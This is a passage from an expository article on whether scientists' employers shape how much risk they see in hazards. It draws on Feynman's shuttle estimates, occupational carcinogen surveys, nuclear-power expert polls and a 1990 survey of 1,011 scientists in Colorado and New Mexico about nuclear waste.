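# Institutional affiliation and risk perception among scientists and engineers

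## What a difference between employers can and cannot show

Scientists at universities and in state or local government see more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than scientists who work as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private research laboratories. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found this difference regardless of field of research. Since the 1980s social scientists have looked for similar gaps among engineers, toxicologists and, more recently, AI researchers.

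The people who know a hazardous technology best often earn their living from it. Governments and courts still rely on their judgment, and anyone who hears a company's toxicologists call a chemical safe has to decide how much to discount that opinion. A difference in perceived risk between scientists with different employers is a poor guide to that decision on its own, because several quite different processes can produce it.

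Perceived risk is a person's judgment of how dangerous something is, given as a rating or a probability. An affiliation effect is a difference in perceived risk between experts who work for different kinds of employers. The term does not specify what causes the difference or which experts are right.

### Measuring perceived risk

Most of the older studies use rating scales. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues divided the handling of nuclear waste into four stages, from the production of nuclear energy to permanent storage. People rated each stage from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). Some people worry more about hazards in general, so the researchers also asked how critical it was, from 1 to 10, that government act against radioactive waste and against six other hazards, including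 handguns, saccharin and downhill skiing. They subtracted each person's average for the six from their score for waste. Someone who gives waste an 8 and the other hazards an average of 5 scores +3, and so does a less worried person who gives 5 and 2. The researchers treated all these answers as proxies for beliefs, and noted that the scientists in their samples complained most about the response categories.

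Probabilities share a unit, but comparing them between groups can still mislead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with AI researchers who had answered a 2023 survey. The researchers' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%. Their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Two groups of employees could therefore have the same median and very different means. The Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the event. Its members had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later, picking a range instead of writing a number, so readers can learn little about either group from the gap between the two means.

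Other researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement. In *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice*, experts on electromagnetic fields answered on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). On the statement that the health risks are highly uncertain, the "pro-science" experts averaged 1.9 and the "early warners" averaged 3.5. An item like this measures a view about the state of the evidence, which is not quite the same as a view about danger. This problem is general. In *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019) found that many surveys use generic questions that don't specify a dimension of risk, or questions only about probability.

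A lower rating is not by itself an error, partly because two people can agree on every fact and still mean different things by "risk". In *Rating the Risks*, experts and several groups of lay people gave the least risky of 30 activities a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded the experts equated risk with yearly deaths. Lay people's scores followed annual deaths only moderately, and also reflected dread, the chance that a mishap would kill, and the death toll in a disastrous year. The experts rated nuclear power far lower than students, one of the lay groups, did, but that difference does not require either group to have been wrong about how many people it killed in a normal year.

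The lower rating also can't be presumed accurate just because an expert gave it. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that the experts' judgments were more accurate.

### Five explanations for the same gap

Selection means that people who already see little risk are likelier to take, or to get an offer of, a job in the industry. Suppose 1,000 scientists rate a hazard on a scale where higher numbers mean more danger. Half of them rate it 4 and half rate it 2. Then 10% of the worried half and 30% of the unworried half join the industry, which gives the industry 50 people at 4 and 150 people at 2. The averages inside and outside are:

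$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 150 \times 2}{200} = 2.5 \qquad \frac{450 \times 4 + 350 \times 2}{800} = 3.125$$

A survey would find a gap of 0.625 points, though nobody changed their mind. Attrition can widen this gap if people who come to see high risk are more likely to leave, because their departure changes the average view of those who stay. If 20 of the 50 worried employees resign, the industry average drops to 2.33, even though the remaining employees' views are the same.

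Organizational psychologists have a theory of this kind, which Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, trace to a 1987 address by Ben Schneider. He argued that organizations attract and hire similar people and lose those who do not fit. Support for the theory is thin. Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Do the People Make the Place?*, found 321 studies that built hypotheses on it. Only 77 tested any part of it, and only one published study directly tested the central claim that the process makes organizations homogeneous. If selection and attrition explain an affiliation effect, newcomers should already differ from their peers on the first day, leavers should differ from stayers, and each person's rating should stay roughly constant through a career.

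Socialization is a change in someone's beliefs caused by working in an organization. Suppose the industry hires 100 people from each half of the 1,000, so that its recruits start out like everyone else, and each recruit then lowers their rating by 0.625 on the job. The gap is as large as before, so a survey taken on one day cannot distinguish the two explanations. Comparing veterans with recruits doesn't help either, because socialization should make veterans calmer, but so should attrition, if the more worried employees quit. Only repeated measurements of the same people can show which explanation is right.

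Insiders may also know more. An engineer who has watched a waste container survive a crash test has a reason for a low risk rating that an outside biologist lacks, though knowledge can also raise the rating if the engineer has read the file of near misses. If knowledge explains the gap, the gap should shrink when researchers compare insiders and outsiders who know the same things, and the insiders' estimates should be more accurate. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested their respondents on radiation, but they called the test rudimentary, and a general quiz of that sort would miss most of what an employee learns about a particular plant. Knowledge also overlaps with socialization, since people pick up much of it at work. It is hard to see how a questionnaire alone could show whether employees formed their views from facts or from being around colleagues.

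Trust in the operator, the organization that runs the hazardous activity, is another possible explanation for the gap between employers. Social trust is willingness to rely on those who manage a hazard, based on their perceived competence, honesty or shared values. An employee who has met the safety staff may rate a hazard low because she expects them to contain it. If trust is the explanation, the gap would narrow among people with equal trust and be widest on questions that bring the operator to mind. Researchers disagree about whether trust affects risk perception or the other way around, since a person who thinks the waste is harmless has little reason to distrust the people storing it.

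The last possible explanation is an expression effect, a gap between what employees believe and what they say, caused by loyalty, pay, contracts or publicity. It should show up as a difference between signed and anonymous answers, between what people say before and soon after they leave, or between their public statements and their private conduct. Asking people directly is less useful than it seems, because an expert under pressure from an employer has the same reasons for caution when answering. The electromagnetic-field experts' average of 3.9 out of 5 on the statement that they could give advice "uncensored by my corporate hierarchy" is therefore only partly reassuring.

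Nothing prevents all five from operating in one company at once.

### Other differences between the two workforces

A difference in ratings between employers may be due to a confounder, a third factor that is related to both the employer and the rating and so creates or exaggerates a link between them. Discipline is the obvious one. According to *Politics and scientific expertise*, life scientists perceive more risk from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers do. Suppose every biologist rates a hazard 4 and every engineer rates it 2, wherever they work. A company with four engineers to each biologist would average 2.4 and a university with equal numbers would average 3, even though the employer had no effect on anyone's rating. Comparing engineers only with engineers would show no difference between the two employers.

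Sex can confound in the same way. *Early labor market experience and preferences for social spending* (2025), a Swiss study of a different attitude, found that young people who favored more social spending tended to end up in occupations that depended less on exports. Women both favored social spending more and were more likely to enter those occupations, so the apparent selection by political preference became notably weaker, though it did not vanish, once the analysis accounted for sex.

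The evidence on political outlook is mixed. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that some elite groups' worries about new technologies were partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of how state legislators, but not scientists, saw the risks of nuclear waste. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* may reconcile these findings: worldviews and values influence scientists too, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, politics should influence scientists' views of a novel technology more than their views of a familiar one.

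Adjusting for such factors statistically helps, but it can remove too much. If years in a company also shift a person's politics, comparing only people with the same politics hides part of the employer's influence.

### Following people and checking outcomes

The most direct remedy is to question the same people before and after they change jobs. The Swiss researcher questioned 921 people before and after they entered work for the first time. Those whose occupations were one standard deviation more dependent on exports were 7.5 percentage points less likely to favor more social spending. Controlling for their views before the first job reduced this gap to about 5.5 points. Some of the gap therefore existed beforehand, and most of it seems to have arisen afterwards. However, a single survey question measures earlier views imperfectly, so the remaining 5.5 points may still partly reflect selection.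 Two other findings are especially relevant to scientists. Only university graduates sorted themselves into occupations according to their earlier views, and among people aged 30 to 65, a change in occupational exposure had no detectable effect on their views.

Findings about attitudes to social spending may not carry over to risk perception, because the mix of causes varies with the trait. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, followed German workers from 2005 to 2017 and found that selection, attrition and socialization all contributed to the link between personality and occupation. *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values* found little sign that values predicted who took a job in a public school, but did find that values changed after people started work.

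An experiment can rule out selection by assigning people to employers at random. Courts often hear opposing experts disagree about how dangerous an offender is, and Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, asked whether lawyers choose sympathetic experts or experts come to favor the side that pays them. In the experiment behind *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and randomly assigned them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defense. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. An employer can evidently influence risk judgments even without selection. It is less clear whether the experts believed their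 scores or adjusted them to suit the client, though Murrie and Boccaccini report that many failed to recognize their own vulnerability to bias. Researchers cannot, however, randomly assign scientists to spend a decade at a chemical company.

Private conduct offers some evidence on that remaining question. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013) examined whether the finance staff who packaged mortgages into investments had secretly expected a crash, by comparing their own house purchases with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not follow housing. From 2004 to 2006 the mortgage specialists bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones, and their housing investments did worse than those of either comparison group. People also buy houses to live in, but someone who expected a collapse would not buy this way. The case suggests sincere belief more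 than concealment, and the steep fall in prices that followed shows that these insiders were wrong.

Research on perceived risk rarely checks judgments against outcomes. When Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tested insurance underwriters' judgments of life-threatening events in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, they found only one earlier study of the kind, with 15 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts about AI from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. Researchers could in principle use a panel like this to follow members who change employers and score their forecasts as events occur. They could never score a forecast of human extinction, so they would have to judge accuracy by smaller and nearer events.

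### Technology risk and operator risk

A question such as "how risky is nuclear waste?" mixes technology risk, which is the danger a technology poses no matter who develops it, with operator risk, which is the danger that comes from how a particular organization handles it. The same respondent may answer with a 5 when thinking of the material and a 2 when thinking of the crew that drives the trucks.

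The distinction matters most where worried people have a reason to join. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An engineer may believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, expect someone to build it regardless, and take a job at the lab she considers most careful. She can consistently rate the technology risk high and her employer's operator risk low. Enough recruits like her would reverse the earlier example. If 30% of the worried scientists and 10% of the unworried ones join, the average rating of the technology is 3.5 inside the industry and 2.875 outside it, and a survey about the technology alone would show more alarm among insiders than outsiders.

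## Evidence from the 1980s: shuttle engineers, occupational health scientists and nuclear experts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident included an appendix by the physicist Richard Feynman, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA managers gave the very low ones.

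### How engineers and managers reached their figures

The figure near 1 in 100 came from counting failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling onto a city. He went through the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early design errors that engineers had since fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. With special care in inspection and choice of parts, the rate might drop below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

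Feynman found no comparable calculation behind the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. He pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and said that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment, while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, if the managers' figure rested on engineering judgment, the engineers' own judgment was so different.

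Feynman (1987) later described collecting some of the estimates at NASA's Marshall center, where he asked three engineers and a middle manager to write down the probability that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote something equivalent to about 1 in 200, although his appendix gives the Marshall engineers' estimate as 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, less 1 in 100,000, which implies a probability of failure about 500 times lower than the engineers wrote. He had also trained as an engineer, so a difference in field is not an obvious explanation, and people with the same employer evidently do not all share one view of a risk.

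The engine estimates also differed between employers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, far below the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half, and he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess gives a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. Engineers closer to the manufacturer gave lower estimates, which is what an affiliation effect would look like within one profession. But the engineers' estimates came from informal interviews with an unknown number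 of people, and Rocketdyne's engineers may also have known things about the engine that the others did not.

Feynman suggested two reasons for the managers' optimism. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, which would be an expression effect, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In his later theory, which combines the two, NASA's leaders had exaggerated to Congress how cheaply and how often the shuttle could fly, and then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties so that they could keep making their case "honestly". He presented this as a guess and acknowledged that other people had disputed it.

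In avionics, the shuttle's computer systems, Feynman found that managers and engineers communicated well and kept their standards, so the breakdown elsewhere was not inevitable. But he gave no failure estimates from the two groups there, so it isn't clear that they agreed about the risk. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F when the temperature was 29°F. A Thiokol manager named Lund at first agreed with them, but reversed his position after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". Socialization usually implies a much slower change of belief, and Lund may have changed only his decision.

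### Checking the estimates against 135 flights

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about 1 in 68. If every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in a loss, the chance of at least two losses is:

$$1-(1-p)^{135}-135\,p\,(1-p)^{134}$$

If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight were right, the probability of at least two losses in the shuttle's 135 flights would be about 39%. It would be slightly less than one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

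Early flights were far more dangerous than the overall record suggests. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's risk model and the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights to estimate how risky earlier flights had been. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents revealed its main causes. By the end of the program it had fallen by almost a factor of ten. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce the estimates, which are 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10. This may be a little too pessimistic, since at 1 in 10 the shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did.

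On these numbers the engineers were also too optimistic, by about a factor of ten, though much of that error was probably unavoidable. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis could have predicted then, because nobody yet appreciated some of the dangers. A well-informed person in 1986 might have arrived at about 1 in 50. The engineers' figure was within a factor of two of that, while the managers' was too low by a factor of 2,000. Formal analysis had not settled the matter at the time. Two of the earlier predictions that Benjamin and colleagues plot were 1 in 35 and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

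The flight record isn't enough to tell whether Rocketdyne's engineers or Marshall's were closer. A booster seal failed on Challenger and insulating foam damaged Columbia's wing, so neither shuttle was lost to an engine. Even if the engines had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there was a 26% chance of getting through 135 flights without such a loss. Feynman also questioned people after the Challenger accident, when engineers had good reason to be pessimistic, though the manager at Marshall had seen the same accident and still answered 1 in 100,000.

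### Occupational health scientists and carcinogens

Feynman spoke to whoever could help him understand the shuttle, whereas Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, set out to compare employers systematically. In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had proposed a standard for identifying and regulating carcinogens. Lynn analyzed responses to the proposal and came to suspect that scientists' views on regulation influenced their choice of scientific assumptions, and that those views were linked to where they worked.

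She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards, around New York and Cincinnati and in North Carolina. They worked in industry, government or universities. She took most of the names from the membership lists of professional associations, grouped them by employer and profession, and then selected at random. University department heads and the heads of government agencies supplied the names of their physicians, which gave them some influence over who was in the sample. In most groups, 75% to 85% responded to the first request, a high rate for a survey of this kind.

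One of Lynn's main questions was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no damage. If they do, a factory can safely expose its workers to doses below it. Under the rival linear model, a single interaction with a single cell can start the harm, so no dose is entirely safe. The National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for either model. Lynn also asked whether a substance that definitely causes tumors in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that endangers people. A third question, taken from an earlier opinion poll, was whether events such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had made the risks of advanced technology seem greater than they were.

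| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens have a threshold | 80% | 37% | 61% |
| Animal carcinogens pose a risk to humans | 27% | 69% | 52% |
| Such events exaggerated technology's risks | 82% | about half | about half |

On the two questions about cancer, university scientists fell between the other groups. Very few industry scientists wanted environmental rules weakened, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. But 67% wanted no change to rules protecting employees from risks such as cancer, while 80% of government scientists wanted stricter ones. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about how much danger remained than about whether workers deserve protection.

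Respondents' political views were related to their scientific answers. Among those who believed in thresholds, 63% had voted for Ronald Reagan in the 1980 presidential election, compared with 30% of those who did not believe in them. Of the industry scientists, 74% had voted for him. Lynn concluded that when the science is uncertain, the consequences for regulation influence which assumptions scientists choose, consciously or not.

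Lynn found that the gap between employers remained after she controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but she did not list political views among her controls. A rough calculation from her figures suggests that voting can account for at most about half of the gap. In her sample, 31 of 39 Reagan voters (79%) believed in thresholds, as did 18 of 36 Carter voters (50%). If belief depended only on a person's vote, about 72% of the industry scientists would have believed in thresholds, and so would at least 50% of the government scientists, even if none of them had voted for Reagan. That is a difference of at most about 22 points, whereas the actual shares were 80% and 37%, a difference of 43 points. The estimate is rough because the voting comparison covers only 75 of the 136 people and a single vote is a crude measure of politics.

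Older academics were also slightly more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. Lynn's explanation was that they had entered the field when workers' exposures were high and the right recommendations seemed clear, and that by the 1970s they may have thought the government was becoming overprotective.

### Scientists, critics and nuclear power

In Lynn's study, conservatives tended to make less protective assumptions. Rothman and Lichter focused more on the politics of people who considered a technology dangerous, and their 1987 article on nuclear energy presented scientists as largely supportive of it. They had polled 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, chosen at random from Who's Who listings, and summarized the results in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, a 1986 column for the Christian Science Monitor. The scientists endorsed the safety of American nuclear plants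 by about 6 to 1, and two in three would live near a reactor. Because such listings favor people with established careers, the poll may represent younger scientists less well.

Support for nuclear power was stronger among scientists who worked on energy. Just over three in four of the 1,000 scientists surveyed thought the technology was understood well enough to solve any problems that might arise. Among energy scientists, 91% were confident of this, according to a letter in the AEI Journal on Government and Society. A physicist quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books* cited polls with a smaller difference, in which 89% of all scientists and 95% of those in energy-related fields favored nuclear power. Energy scientists could be more supportive because they know more, because their careers depend on the field, or because people who already support nuclear power are more likely to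 enter it.

In *Nuclear Power* (1983), Cohen and Lichter used a postal survey from the same research project to examine whether support was confined to people with a stake in the industry. They wrote in October 1980 to 472 people with influence over American nuclear policy, and 58% replied. The respondents were nuclear executives, financiers, regulators, members and staff of Congress, outside experts, and the leaders of environmental and antinuclear groups. Of the outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power, the same share as in a separate survey of 279 energy scientists. Cohen and Lichter argued that such confidence could not be attributed to self-interested industrialists.

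In Cohen and Lichter's own figures, however, 93% of the industry group wanted to develop nuclear power rapidly, compared with 69% of outside experts and 70% of energy scientists. Only 2% of the industry group called the risks unacceptable, compared with about one in eight outside experts, one in five energy scientists and three in eight regulators outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees nuclear plants. Virtually nobody at the commission itself called them unacceptable, and Cohen and Lichter acknowledged that this might be regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to protect and promote the industry it regulates. Most experts supported nuclear power wherever they worked, but the industry group was markedly less worried than the outside experts and energy scientists. It is unclear whether employment caused this difference, because the industry group consisted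 of executives and public relations staff, not scientists.

Some of the "outside" experts were themselves consultants at major nuclear service firms. University scientists can have similar ties. *Corporate Connections of Notable Scientists*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, looked at 32 scientists who had signed a statement on energy policy. Of the 26 at universities, two-thirds had personal links with big business, for instance as consultants to companies involved in building reactors. Scientists who sign public statements are not typical, but a survey that recorded only their employer would have counted all 26 as academics.

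The case for ideology rests partly on the activists' answers. Most of them rated 11 of 13 possible problems with nuclear power as very serious, from reactor design to sabotage. Cohen and Lichter suspected that people who made so few distinctions had decided to oppose nuclear power before they found dangers in it. The activists also said that environmental, social and moral considerations should guide nuclear policy more than scientific ones. However, there were only 12 activists, and all led organizations that campaigned on the issue, so their opposition is unsurprising. If uniform answers are a sign of ideology, the same applies to the industry group, which also made few distinctions, but in the other direction. Only 2% thought reactor design was a very serious problem, and only 1% thought radioactive releases were.

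A more basic objection is that Rothman and Lichter treat scientists as a neutral standard from which the critics depart. Plutzer et al. (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, tested this with a telephone survey of random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. On Rothman and Lichter's theory, journalists should be the most skeptical of safety claims, because they are especially liberal, and scientists should be free of ideological bias. The survey found that ideology influenced judgments of safety in all three groups, and that profession still had a small effect after controlling for other factors. Lynn's results on thresholds agree with this. Ideology seems to affect how dangerous both supporters and critics think a technology is, and a consensus among scientists does not prove that only the critics are biased.

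All of these researchers had trouble separating employer, field and politics. Feynman could compare people with the same training and employer, but he did not ask about their politics. Lynn limited her study to two related professions, which removed most differences of field, but she did not control for politics. In Cohen and Lichter's survey, respondents' employers, jobs and training varied together. To separate employer, field and politics, a researcher would need to survey scientists from many fields at each kind of employer and know each scientist's politics. The survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers in Colorado and New Mexico came closer to that.

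## The Colorado and New Mexico survey of 1,011 scientists

By 1990, people in Colorado and New Mexico had been arguing about nuclear waste for years. Colorado had Rocky Flats, a factory that made parts for nuclear weapons. New Mexico had two national laboratories that worked on weapons, Los Alamos and Sandia, and an underground store for radioactive waste, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which had not yet opened. *Modeling the Effects of Uncertainty on Fear of Nuclear Waste* (Bassett and Jenkins-Smith, 1992) gives this long controversy as the reason for surveying the two states. In July 1990, the University of New Mexico's Institute for Public Policy mailed scientists in both states a survey of more than 70 questions. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared the answers by field and employer in *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993).

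The 1991 report that Jenkins-Smith and colleagues wrote for Sandia almost certainly describes the same survey. Its sample of scientists has 570 people from Colorado and 441 from New Mexico, 1,011 in total. The questionnaire printed in the report covers the topics of the 1993 article, including how near an environmental disaster is and whether society has to accept "some risks and sacrifices". Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also thank Barke for his help.

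### Who answered

The researchers randomly sampled members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, from its sections for physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering. The sample therefore included several fields at each kind of employer, whereas Lynn's study covered only two related professions. But people who join such a society may take more interest in public questions than their colleagues do, and an engineer who runs a plant and publishes nothing has less reason to join.

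In New Mexico, 441 of 590 people (75%) replied. The Sandia report gives a response rate of 67% for Colorado, but 570 replies from 923 people is 62%. This is most likely an error in the table, because 67% is the rate for both states together (1,011 of 1,513). Bassett and Jenkins-Smith printed the same figure again a year later. Both 62% and 67% are good response rates for a mail survey.

A third of the scientists still did not answer. Researchers can test whether nonrespondents hold different views by comparing early replies with late ones, assuming that people who answer slowly resemble those who never answer. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues made this comparison only for groups with response rates below 60%, such as business people and legislators, so it did not cover the scientists.

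### How much risk the scientists saw

The scientists rated each of the four stages of waste handling on the five-point scale, where a higher number means less perceived risk. The researchers put the same questions to 1,098 members of the public, and to members of business associations and the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

| Average rating (1 = extreme risk, 5 = no risk) | Scientists | Business | Public | Sierra Club |
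|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production of nuclear energy | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.31 | 2.05 |
| Temporary storage | 2.91 | 2.73 | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Transport | 3.00 | 2.73 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Permanent storage | 3.16 | 2.87 | 2.26 | 2.02 |

Scientists saw temporary storage as the riskiest stage, but they still rated it less risky than the public rated any stage. The gap was widest for transport, at 0.94 points. Some of the difference could come from the survey method, since the public answered by telephone and the scientists by mail.

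The scientists disagreed a lot, although their average ratings were near the middle of the scale. A quarter of them thought permanent storage posed extreme risk or a lot of risk, while 43% thought it posed slight risk or none. They were not hesitant about these views. Bassett and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists who were sure of their beliefs rated the risk no higher or lower, on average, than those who were unsure, but Sierra Club members who were surer saw more risk.

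The survey's second measure was the standardized urgency score, a person's score for radioactive waste minus their average for six other hazards. Scientists gave waste an average of 7.66 out of 10. Their averages for the other hazards were 2.53 for saccharin, 7.02 for nuclear energy, 1.62 for downhill skiing, 5.27 for genetic engineering, 7.28 for handguns and 5.91 for coal energy. The standardized score is then:

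$$7.66-\frac{2.53+7.02+1.62+5.27+7.28+5.91}{6}=7.66-4.94=2.72$$

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues report 2.55. They calculated a score for each person before averaging, so the difference may be due to people who skipped some of the questions. The same calculation for the business sample gives 3.11, which matches the published figure.

The public's score was 3.25, so the scientists thought waste less urgent than the public did even after this adjustment. One problem with the adjustment is that nuclear energy is among the six comparison hazards, so a person who worries about everything nuclear gets a lower score than one who worries only about waste. If nuclear energy were left out, the scientists' averages would give a score of 3.14. Scientists also thought handguns more urgent than the public did, which lowers their waste score even though it has nothing to do with waste.

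### Differences by field and by employer

Life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental management, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented to them. On some questions about public priorities and government action, Barke and Jenkins-Smith found significant variation among the life scientists or among the physical scientists.

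Perceived nuclear risk also varied by employer, regardless of field. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw more risk than consultants, federal scientists and those in private research. Other researchers have found a similar affiliation effect among toxicologists for chemicals. Because both groups included government scientists, the split was not between public and private employers.

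In the abstract of the article, Barke and Jenkins-Smith give the direction of the gap and report that it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A significant gap can still be small. The scientists' ratings of nuclear energy had a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers spread around the average, of about 0.91. If the survey had compared two groups of 500 people, the smallest difference to count as significant at the usual 5% level would have been about:

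$$1.96 \times 0.91 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.11$$

With two groups of 100, the smallest statistically significant gap would have been about 0.25 points. The scientists and the public were 0.69 points apart on the same question. An employer gap could therefore have been significant while being a small fraction of the gap between scientists and the public, so this study is not evidence that employers make a large difference.

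The breadth of the result may be its most informative feature. Scientists with different employers also differed in the priority they gave to environmental risks, in how near they thought an environmental disaster was, in their willingness to impose risks on people without consent, and in whether they thought society must accept some risks and sacrifices. The question about disaster mentioned pollution, global warming and the ozone layer, not radiation. Learning at work how strong waste containers are gives an engineer reason to rate transport as safe, but teaches nothing about the ozone layer. Inside knowledge of nuclear waste therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern. Selection could explain it, if people with a certain outlook on environmental danger prefer certain employers. Socialization could too, if years in an organization change a person's view of environmental risk in general.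 The scientists answered only once, so the survey cannot separate these two explanations.

### Where the weapons laboratories fit

The questionnaire in the Sandia report offered eight answers to the question about employer: private research, private or non-profit, federal agency, state agency, county or city agency, business/consultant, university, and other. People who retell this study often describe it as a comparison of nuclear-industry and weapons-laboratory staff with academics, but the questionnaire had no separate option for the nuclear industry or national laboratories.

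An engineer at a nuclear power company would probably have ticked "business/consultant", as would oil geologists and water supply consultants. The abstract uses "business consultants", which sounds narrower and may mislead readers about who was in the group. The federal category was just as mixed, because Colorado has large federal laboratories for weather research and measurement standards, whose scientists had no particular stake in nuclear waste. If only the scientists with a nuclear connection saw less risk, mixing them with the others would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

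It is harder to tell which category staff at Los Alamos and Sandia chose. The Department of Energy owned both laboratories, but a private company, Sandia Corporation, ran Sandia, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. A Sandia physicist could reasonably have ticked "private research", "federal agency" or "other". A Los Alamos physicist could have ticked any of those, or "university", since the university paid her salary.

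These choices matter because 44% of the replies came from New Mexico, and laboratory staff may have sent a large share of them. If laboratory staff saw less risk than other scientists and mostly ticked "federal agency" or "private research", they could have produced much of the gap. If many of those at Los Alamos ticked "university" instead, their answers made campus scientists look less worried than they were, and the true gap between laboratories and campuses was larger than the survey showed. The retelling could therefore be roughly right about who saw less risk, but Barke and Jenkins-Smith's categories are not enough to confirm it.

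### Sandia's role in the survey

Sandia, a laboratory with an interest in nuclear waste, also paid for this survey of how dangerous people think the waste is. It funded the work through a contract with university researchers, who wrote that the conclusions were their own. The finding about employers is unflattering to Sandia because it gives critics a reason to discount what laboratory scientists say. The funding could have influenced the answers more than the analysis. Each questionnaire carried a number for tracking replies, and although the researchers promised confidentiality, a Sandia employee who knew who was paying might have answered cautiously. Such caution would be an expression effect and would have widened the gap.

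Leo Gomez, a Sandia scientist, helped write the test of radiation knowledge. It had three statements: that artificial radiation has produced new species, that artificial and natural radiation have the same effects, and that the body can repair tissue damaged by radiation. Scientists got an average of 2.27 right, compared with 0.87 for the public, and those with higher scores saw less risk.

This link between test scores and perceived risk is weaker evidence than it seems that people who know more worry less, because the test partly measured how relaxed people already were about radiation. The right answer to each statement was the reassuring one, so someone who knew little about radiation but assumed it was fairly harmless would have scored three out of three. The questionnaire also included a statement that waste stays radioactive for many human lifetimes, which is true but not reassuring.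 Jenkins-Smith and colleagues left it out of the score.

Several scientists also objected to the statement about tissue repair, because the answer depends on the dose. About 6% of them gave the "wrong" answer and then explained that the body cannot repair the damage from a high dose. Counting these answers as correct did not change the results.

### Sex, age and beliefs

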